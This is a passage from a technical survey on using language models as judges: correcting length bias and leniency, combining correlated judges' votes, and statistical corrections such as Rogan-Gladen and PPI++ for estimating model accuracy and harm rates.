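The best-known adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily exploit the judge's preference for longer answers. When they asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

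To remove this effect, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by the difference in length between the two answers, scaled so that a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, the evaluator sets the length term to 0 and averages the predicted chances of winning.

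Suppose a model's answers are 100 words longer than the baseline's in 800 comparisons and 100 words shorter in 200, and ignore the instruction term.

| Model's answer | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 480 | 60% | +0.41 |
| Shorter | 200 | 60 | 30% | −0.85 |

The raw win rate is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%, which makes the model look slightly better than the baseline. The length term is equally large in both rows but has opposite signs, so averaging the two log-odds cancels it and leaves the model term, (0.41 − 0.85)/2, or −0.22. That corresponds to a win rate of 44.5%, so the model looks worse than the baseline after the adjustment.

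With length control, GPT-4's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The correlation between the ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A gain of that size could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The adjustment also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut almost every answer to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, answers cut this way had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. A simpler method averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, which would give 45% in the example above. This method was far easier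 to cheat, and the same trick raised its score by 40.8 points.

### When longer answers really are better

The regression uses no human labels, so it can't show why longer answers win. In the example, the judge may favor padding, or the model may write more when there is more to say. Both explanations fit the 1,000 verdicts and give the same adjusted rate of 44.5%. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length.

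Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the judge tended to prefer the single copy. They also had GPT-4 answer under three different prompts, and asked people and a GPT-4 judge to compare these answers with its ordinary ones. The table shows the win rates in per cent. For the last column, people compared each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

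| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The raw rates were within about 5 points of people's preferences, while the length-controlled rates were off by 24, 7 and 17 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable because people value length too.

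That comparison is a little unfair because length control is meant to predict the result at equal length, not people's overall preference, so the last column is a better test. The length-controlled rates differ from it by 6, 2 and 10 points, and the raw rates by 14, 10 and 11. Length control came closer to what it is meant to estimate, but it underrated the answers to the third prompt by almost 10 points, so it seems to have removed some real quality along with the effect of length.

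Matching answers with references of similar length before grading worked better. The judge's win rates were then within about 1 point of those from human judges. But this method requires reference answers of several lengths, and forcing an answer to a given length may change its quality.

Whether to adjust scores for length depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the aim is to measure which answers people prefer, the adjustment can remove part of that preference. It can also remove part of the harm a grader is trying to measure, because a long reply to a dangerous request may contain more usable instructions than a short one.

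### Measuring the bias against human ratings

An evaluator who has human labels can remove the part of a judge's preference that people don't share and keep the rest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating requests written by language learners, subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each response and regresses the difference on length. In its simulated data, people also gave longer responses higher scores, but the correlation was stronger for the judges (0.56) than for people (0.38). The judges overrated a response by 0.23 points for every 9.5 words above the average length. A response 19 words longer than average would therefore lose 0.46 points and keep the rest of its advantage. None of the tutorial's earlier checks of reliability and agreement had detected this bias.

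Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, extend the idea to many features at once. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each response has a hidden human score and that the judge's score follows from it:

judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

A feature might be the response's length or the amount of bold text. A positive γ means the judge favours the feature more than people do, and a γ of 0 means the judge and people value it equally.

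To fit the model, the evaluator first finds the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from the judge's output probabilities or by asking it many times (50 in the study). The evaluator then converts these probabilities into a single score. A regression for ordered ratings predicts the human labels from that score and the features.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on about 2,780 responses that people had rated with rubrics, from the benchmark BigGen Bench, and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fitted it with 20 to 320 human labels. Averaged over the judges, Bridge predicted people's ratings more accurately than the raw verdicts did. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, so ratings it gave a 70% chance occurred closer to 70% of the time. It was never worse than a plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and it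 was clearly better on BigGen Bench.

But that improvement came from learning how the judge's scale corresponds to people's, without using any features. Adding features brought smaller gains, and accuracy improved noticeably only on Chatbot Arena.

Surprisingly, all six judges seemed to value length less than people did. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used in AlpacaEval, seemed to as well. If this is right, controlling for length moves such a judge's scores further from people's. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that their result conflicts with that of Dubois and colleagues because their study looked at individual answers, while the earlier work compared whole models.

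Random errors by the judge could also partly explain why judges appear to undervalue length, because Bridge's equation doesn't account for them. Suppose a judge values length exactly as people do but also makes random errors. Among responses with the same judge score, people will then tend to rate the longer ones higher, and the regression will wrongly indicate that the judge undervalues length. Regressing the difference between the two scores on length, as the tutorial does, avoids this problem if both scores use the same scale. In addition, the evidence that some judges reward padding comes from controlled pairs, where length and quality don't go together. It therefore seems too early to say that judges in general undervalue length.

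### Leniency, and the Singapore study

A lenient judge gives higher scores, or accepts more outputs, than people do. *Skewed Score* estimates leniency using a regression with a term for each grader. The regression also has terms for the model that wrote the response, for particular pairings of grader and model (to detect self-preference) and for length. In one simulated example, human and AI graders appeared to disagree badly, with an agreement score below 0. Subtracting each grader's average leniency raised agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement was a constant difference in leniency. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a similar regression to compare judges with human reference scores, and its estimates of self-preference hardly changed when it added a length term.

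When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether something is correct, leniency means high sensitivity and low specificity. In *Beyond Consensus*, a National University of Singapore study by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found that between 86.5% and 95.4% of it was valid.

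Most judges were lenient, typically accepting more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejecting less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no vote among them could have caught it.

A stricter judge can give a less accurate estimate of how much feedback is valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, those rates would give an estimate of 81%, more than 11 points too low. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback would give 94.4%, only 2 points too high. The largest error by a single judge in the study was also an underestimate, 75.2% for a model whose true rate was 92.8%.

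Jain and colleagues corrected the totals by applying the formula for the raw rate to every pair of judge and model. They used one true rate for each model and one sensitivity and specificity for each judge, which left 42 unknowns to estimate from 196 raw rates. The raw rates alone can't determine these unknowns, because good models with strict judges can produce the same rates as worse models with lenient judges. Human labels for some of the models make it possible to tell these cases apart.

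| Method | Maximum error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Rejection if any 4 judges object, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 |

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. The best voting rule rejected an output if at least four judges voted against it, but choosing that threshold also required human labels. The regression did about as well as that rule with one labelled model, and better with more.

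The last two successes in the table are not directly comparable, because 2.8 is the largest error over six models, whereas 1.2 is an average over tests that each held out one model. But with four or more labelled models, the regression had a smaller maximum error than the best vote on the unrepaired data, whichever models were labelled.

The true rates were also easy to guess without a judge. Using the average of the other five models as the estimate for each model would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but it needs labels for about 5,000 pieces of feedback. Labelling the feedback for five of the models took an estimated 200 hours of work.

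The method assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, but it assumes nothing about length. The Rogan-Gladen estimator makes the same assumption about sensitivity and specificity when labels come from another model. If a new model's mistakes were more convincing than those of the labelled models, the judges would miss more of them and the corrected rate would be too high.

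### Adjusting answer probabilities without human labels

An evaluator can adjust for a feature without human labels if the feature certainly has nothing to do with quality. Two such features are the order of two responses and the letters that name them, which can be swapped without changing the text of the responses. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these swaps to correct a judge's preference for a position or for a letter such as "A". Length can't be swapped in this way, because changing a response's length changes its text.

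CalibraEval collects the probability that the judge answers "A" for the original prompt, for a prompt with the positions swapped, and for one with the letters swapped. It then looks for a function that adjusts these probabilities to meet two conditions as closely as possible. Swapping positions should not change the adjusted probability of a response, and the adjusted probabilities of "A" before and after swapping the letters should add up to 1. A further term discourages the useless solution of giving every response 0.5.

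For example, suppose the judge answers "A" with probability 0.70 when A labels the first response and 0.60 when the letters are swapped. The two probabilities add up to 1.30 rather than 1, so the judge favours the letter A. The function might change them to 0.55 and 0.45, so that the first response wins narrowly. This moves the cutoff for choosing A from 0.50 to about 0.65.

The function must also preserve order, so that a higher raw probability of "A" never produces a lower adjusted one. This requirement assumes that the judge's bias towards a letter is unrelated to which response is better. It also limits the method, because moving the cutoff can't help much if the judge's probabilities contain little information about quality.

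Li and colleagues tested six judges on three benchmarks and measured how consistent the verdicts were across the swaps. Average kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.781 to 0.785 for GPT-4o, which was already fairly consistent. Accuracy sometimes improved too, as when GPT-3.5 went from 65.3% to 67.1% on RewardBench. Their main comparison of four methods did not include averaging the verdicts from both orders, which also needs no human labels.

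## Combining the verdicts of several judges

An evaluator who doesn't trust any single judge can have several grade the same outputs and combine their verdicts, most simply by majority vote. This requires more judge calls but no human labels. It works if the judges make different mistakes, because the others can then outvote whichever judge is wrong.

### Majority voting and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If independent judges are each right on 70% of outputs, the majority verdict is right on 78% with three judges, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. With nine judges that are each right on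 40% of outputs, the majority verdict is right on only 27%.

Voting can also make a measured rate more accurate. Suppose three independent judges each have the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 from the earlier example. Their majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, so at a true rate of 10% the measured rate is 9.6%, compared with 12.5% for a single judge.

Now suppose that nine judges are still each right 70% of the time, but on one output in five they all make the same mistake. On the other outputs their mistakes are independent, and the majority is almost always right. The panel's accuracy is then 80% instead of 90%, and adding judges with the same blind spot can't raise it. Agreement is also much weaker evidence that a verdict is right. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges are wrong about once in 2,000 times, compared with 45% of the time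 for the panel with the blind spot.

### The effective number of judges

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same outputs. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times as large as it would be for independent judges. Dividing k by this factor gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would vary equally:

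n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was language inference, which in two of the three data sets means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each data set, all with 100 human labels, and counted the most common human label as correct. On the first data set, MNLI, φ was 0.391:

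n_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13 = 2.2

As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one item if their errors had been independent. Of the 319 unanimous verdicts, 9.1% were wrong.

Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and a panel with only the best judge from each family had an n_eff of 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

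Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous items, where a judge counts as wrong if it sides with a large minority of people. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

Newer models give similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three data sets and found an n_eff between 1.97 and 2.23. It also compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human labels on each item, and found that the 32 judges matched that spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

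More accurate judges can share a larger proportion of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses from the benchmark RewardBench. The "open" judges are small models with downloadable weights, and the mixed panel adds six leading commercial models.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | φ | n_eff | Majority accuracy |
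|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Mixed | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest n_eff was the most accurate, though the mixed panel did best on a safety data set. Hossain and colleagues stress that n_eff measures how much independent information the votes contain and can't predict how often the majority is right. An average correlation also doesn't show which judges share errors. If a small group of judges develops a common weakness, the average can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

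The value of n_eff matters most for calculating uncertainty. Ten judges grading 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether judges favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately and in 52% when they counted each pair once. The extra significant results were correct because the preferred responses really were better, but the same overconfidence would produce false findings where no difference existed. The safe procedure is to combine the votes on each item and treat the item as one observation.

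### A panel against its best member

Kohli also simulated how accurate the nine judges would have been if each had kept its own error rates but voted independently. The table compares the simulated and actual accuracy, in per cent, and includes RewardBench, which Kohli used as a fourth test.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
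| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Independent voting (simulated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The simulation allowed for differences in item difficulty, but these explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voting on MNLI. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. A method that weighted judges using the correlations between them closed 21% of it on RewardBench, but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

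An earlier, widely cited result seems to contradict this. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa.

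| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 but did only about as well as its best member. GPT-4 was a poor choice for this task, perhaps because it relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

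Both findings hold because they compare the panel with different judges. The same pattern appears in Kohli's error rates on a single data set, MNLI, where the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, the panel 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%. When an evaluator has no human labels to show which judge is best, a panel is the safer choice because it avoids the risk of picking a bad one. An evaluator with a labelled sample can find the best judge and may do at least as well with one call per output as with nine.

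Labels can also help choose the panel. The most accurate judges tend to be redundant, so Li and colleagues started with the top five or seven and tried replacing one or two of them. The best replacements raised majority accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points on all four data sets, although the new members ranked only between 11th and 32nd individually. Some of the gain may be luck, since they chose the best of thousands of panels on the same items they used to measure accuracy.

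### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

A majority vote counts every judge equally. The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates how reliable each judge is by comparing its votes with the others', without human labels. For harmful responses, it works as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability that each response is harmful, such as the share of judges that flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the overall rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
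3. Recalculate each response's probability from these estimates. A flag multiplies the odds that the response is harmful by q1/(1 − q0), and a pass multiplies them by (1 − q1)/q0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With a true rate of 10%, the odds that a response is harmful start at 1 to 9. If the judges have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, each flag multiplies the odds by 16 and each pass by about 0.21. A response with two flags and one pass has an 86% probability of being harmful, and a response with one flag and two passes has a 7% probability. The estimated rate is the average of these probabilities over all responses.

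Three judges are just enough to work out error rates from votes alone. Each judge either flags or passes a response, so their votes can form eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true rate and two error rates for each judge. The solution is correct if the judges are better than chance and, among responses with the same true label, their errors are independent.

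That second condition is the weak point, because the model treats any agreement beyond chance as evidence of the truth. Suppose 200 of 2,000 responses are harmful, and three judges all wrongly flag the same 100 harmless ones, such as news reports about weapons. Otherwise they err independently, each missing 20% of the harmful responses and flagging 5% of the remaining harmless ones. Ignoring random error, the model gives these results for each judge:

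| | True value | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful responses | 10% | 14.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The model counts most of the shared false alarms as harmful responses that the judges correctly flagged. The resulting estimates are wrong but match the share of every voting pattern exactly, so no check on the votes could reveal the error. Adding judges that raise the same false alarms would move the estimate to 15%. A random sample of 300 human-labeled responses, however, would include about 15 of the shared false alarms. The evaluator could then treat the panel's majority verdict as a single judge's verdict and use the human labels to correct its rate with PPI++.

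Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that this failure can persist however many judges vote. In their construction, every judge is better than chance, but on one class of items the judges tend to give the same verdict, sometimes the wrong one. A method that assumes independence treats these shared mistakes as overwhelming evidence, so it keeps making a fixed share of errors as the panel grows. If the method is instead given the actual dependence between judges, it can use the strength of their agreement as a clue, and its error rate approaches zero. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate that dependence too.

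On real data, the Dawid-Skene model sometimes beats a majority vote and sometimes does much worse. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5% on comparisons of summaries, but lowered it from 70.1% to 55.1% on a data set of preferences between chatbot responses.

### Separating quality from shared preferences

CARE (confounder-aware aggregation) drops the assumption of independence and assumes instead that hidden factors influence many judges at once. One factor is the true quality of the response, and the others, called confounders, might be its length or style. The method examines how the judges' scores vary together across responses, separates links between particular judges from patterns shared by the whole panel, and splits the shared patterns into factors. It then takes the strongest factor to be quality and scores each response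 on it.

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions with panels of 11 to 20 small models on 12 benchmarks. On the six with numerical scores, the error was on average 13% lower than with a majority vote and 17% lower than with simple averaging. The largest reduction was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote on the data set UltraFeedback, but simple averaging achieved most of that reduction too. On the other six, which have yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts, the version designed for such verdicts always beat the majority vote, by 3 to 21 points.

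These gains are larger than any Kohli found with older methods. Kohli argues that confounder-aware methods face the same limit, because the whole panel shares errors, but did not test CARE. The CARE experiments used small judges, which may have left more room for improvement. CARE's main weakness is how it identifies quality. If nearly all the judges strongly favour long answers, the strongest factor could be length, and CARE would then remove quality as if it were the confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk.

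Another method brings the judges' ratings closer together. In *UDA* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had ten models judge one another's answers in pairs and converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise with a win and fall with a loss. A small neural network adjusts how far each comparison moves the ratings and can turn a clear win into a narrow one. It bases the adjustment on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. Similarity to the judge's own answer can be a sign of self-preference. The network is trained without human labels to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

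On 100 new questions, the adjustment reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who already has all ten sets of ratings would do better to average them. The adjustment would be more useful to someone who wanted to rely on a single judge later.

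Greater agreement did not always mean greater accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510, below its starting value. They also acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### What can be learned without human labels

Disagreement can prove that judges are making mistakes. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30% of responses, one of them must be wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must be below a required accuracy. It never gives a false alarm, but judges can be below that accuracy without triggering it. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing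 Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that logic alone can never show that judges who agree are wrong.

Ranking models requires less information than estimating their true rates. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to find when judges' scores determine the right ranking. For yes-or-no verdicts, the raw rate rises in a straight line with the true rate if the judge is better than chance and errs at the same rates on every model. Ranking the models by raw rate then gives the correct order, even without the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are needed to estimate the true rates.

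Even if judges favour their own answers, the ranking can be recovered with at least two judges and four models, as long as each judge's error rates are the same for all models other than itself.

With three or more score levels, even a judge that treats every model alike may not reveal the right ranking. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 3:

| Model | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average |
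|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.6 |
| B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.8 |

If the judge is always right, B is better. But if it gives a 1 to 40% of the responses that deserve a 2 and grades all others correctly, then all of A's responses deserve a 2, so its true average is 2.0 and A is better. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and Vossler and colleagues proved that, in general, neither unlimited data nor more judges can remove this kind of ambiguity. This is a reason for an evaluator without labels to ask yes-or-no questions.

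Some rankings are still clear, for example when one model gets almost all 3s and another almost all 1s. Vossler and colleagues test whether a ranking holds by varying their assumptions about how accurate the judges are and how much the judges' errors differ between models. Rankings on the science benchmark GPQA barely changed. On MMLU Pro, another benchmark with right and wrong answers, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 when they allowed the judges' errors to vary widely between models.

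Including this uncertainty made the error bars much more reliable. On GPQA, the 95% intervals contained the true rank for 89% of models, compared with 56% for intervals that reflected only the limited number of questions. On the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, the figures were 74% and 37%. The estimated rankings were hardly more accurate, and the intervals were wider, so some models that had seemed clearly different no longer did.

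## Where correction fails: weak judges, model comparisons and rare harms

The earlier calculations used a favorable example, in which the judge has a J of 0.75, the human-labeled responses come from the model under test, and one response in ten is harmful. Real safety evaluations often lack one of these advantages, and the corrections then fail in ways that depend on which one is missing.

### Weak judges

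Suppose the true rate is still 10% and people still label a random 300 of the 2,000 responses, but the judge gets worse. The table shows the standard errors of the two main corrections in percentage points. The human labels alone give a standard error of 1.73 points.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | PPI++ weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 1.35 | 0.52 |
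| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 6.5 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 12.9 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 25.4 | 1.73 | 0.05 |

Rogan-Gladen divides its random errors by J, so a J of 0.10 makes them ten times as large. The PPI++ weight shrinks along with J, and the estimate approaches the average of the human labels. For the judge in the last row, the PPI++ estimate is effectively the average of the 300 human labels, and the judge's other 1,700 verdicts add nothing.

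Rogan-Gladen correction can be less accurate than no correction. The last judge's raw rate would be 21%, 11 points too high, but the corrected rate would have a standard error of 25 points. In about one sample in eight, the estimated J would be negative, so each extra flag would lower the corrected rate. Epidemiologists have long known of this problem. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

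In the Chatbot Arena tests in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals contained the true win rate every time, but only because they were so wide. Their width at least warns readers that the estimate is imprecise. A narrow interval around a wrong answer is worse, and it can occur when an evaluator compares two models.

### Comparing two models with one set of error rates

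PPI++ is safe with a weak judge only if people have labelled responses from the model under test. A developer comparing a new model with an old one may have labels for the old one alone. The obvious shortcut is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old model and apply them to both. The difference between the corrected rates is then simple, because specificity cancels out:

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B)/J

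Fiedler shows that PPI++ does not avoid this problem. When only one model's outputs are labeled, PPI++ is unbiased for the other model only if its weight is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The formula also shows that the shortcut cannot reverse the sign of the raw difference as long as J is positive. If the wrong model is ahead on the raw rates, the correction widens its lead.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have known answers that can stand in for human labels. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning on 717 biology and 1,290 mathematics questions. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample.

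The next table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only. PPI++ used labels for both models on half as many questions, so both methods used the same total number of labels.

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | PPI++, labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
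| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 22 or 33 points behind Qwen, with intervals well away from zero. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw rates already favoured Qwen. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 enlarged it to −33 points. Gemma's corrected accuracy was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

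Some of these judge errors may be reasonable verdicts. A model can pick the right letter after bad reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning then counts as wrong. But an evaluator who wants to measure accuracy has the same problem whatever the cause.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the results then gave almost no information. With Mistral Large in biology, the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overshot by about 9 points, and doubling its labels barely changed the error. Three of its four biology intervals missed the true value. PPI++ depends heavily on the labelled questions when judges are this weak, and all the results come from one random split, so an unlucky draw may explain the overshoot.

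### The difference in J as a warning sign

The shared correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. Fiedler proposes checking this with ΔJ, the judge's J on one model minus its J on the other. The check worked in biology, where ΔJ was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4 31B, with neither interval near zero. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw difference was.

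In mathematics, the check did not clearly flag a problem. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.14 to +0.08. Yet the shared correction showed a significant lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero may only mean that there were too few labels to detect a difference, and when two models are this close, even a small bias can make one wrongly appear better.

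ΔJ can also be exactly zero when the error rates differ. By Fiedler's formula, the bias in the corrected rate of the unlabelled model is

bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0]/J

where Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that model minus those on the labelled one. Suppose the judge is slightly more generous to the unlabelled model, with a sensitivity 0.05 higher and a specificity 0.05 lower. The two changes cancel in J, so ΔJ is 0. But they add up in the bias, which is 0.05/J, or 10 points for a J of 0.5.

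Fiedler found a similar result in engineering, one of two further subjects tested. Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma's answers (0.64) than on Qwen's (0.80), although the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 21 points, when its true lead was 1. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. When the property is rare, (1 − θ) is close to 1, so nearly all of the bias comes from specificity.

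A correct difference between two rates does not show that the rates themselves are correct. In law, Mistral Large's raw rates were 72% and 70%, more than twice the true accuracies of 33% and 31%. The raw difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right because the two errors happened to cancel.

Checking for any of these differences requires labels for both models, and those labels are enough to run PPI++ on each. The check therefore saves labels only if the evaluator reuses the error rates in later comparisons of the same models. Fiedler recommends using PPI++ with separate labels where possible, and making weaker claims when J is low.

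### When harm is rare

The original judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is 1%, then 20 of 2,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones. The raw rate is therefore 115 out of 2,000, or 5.75%, and about six in seven flags are false alarms.

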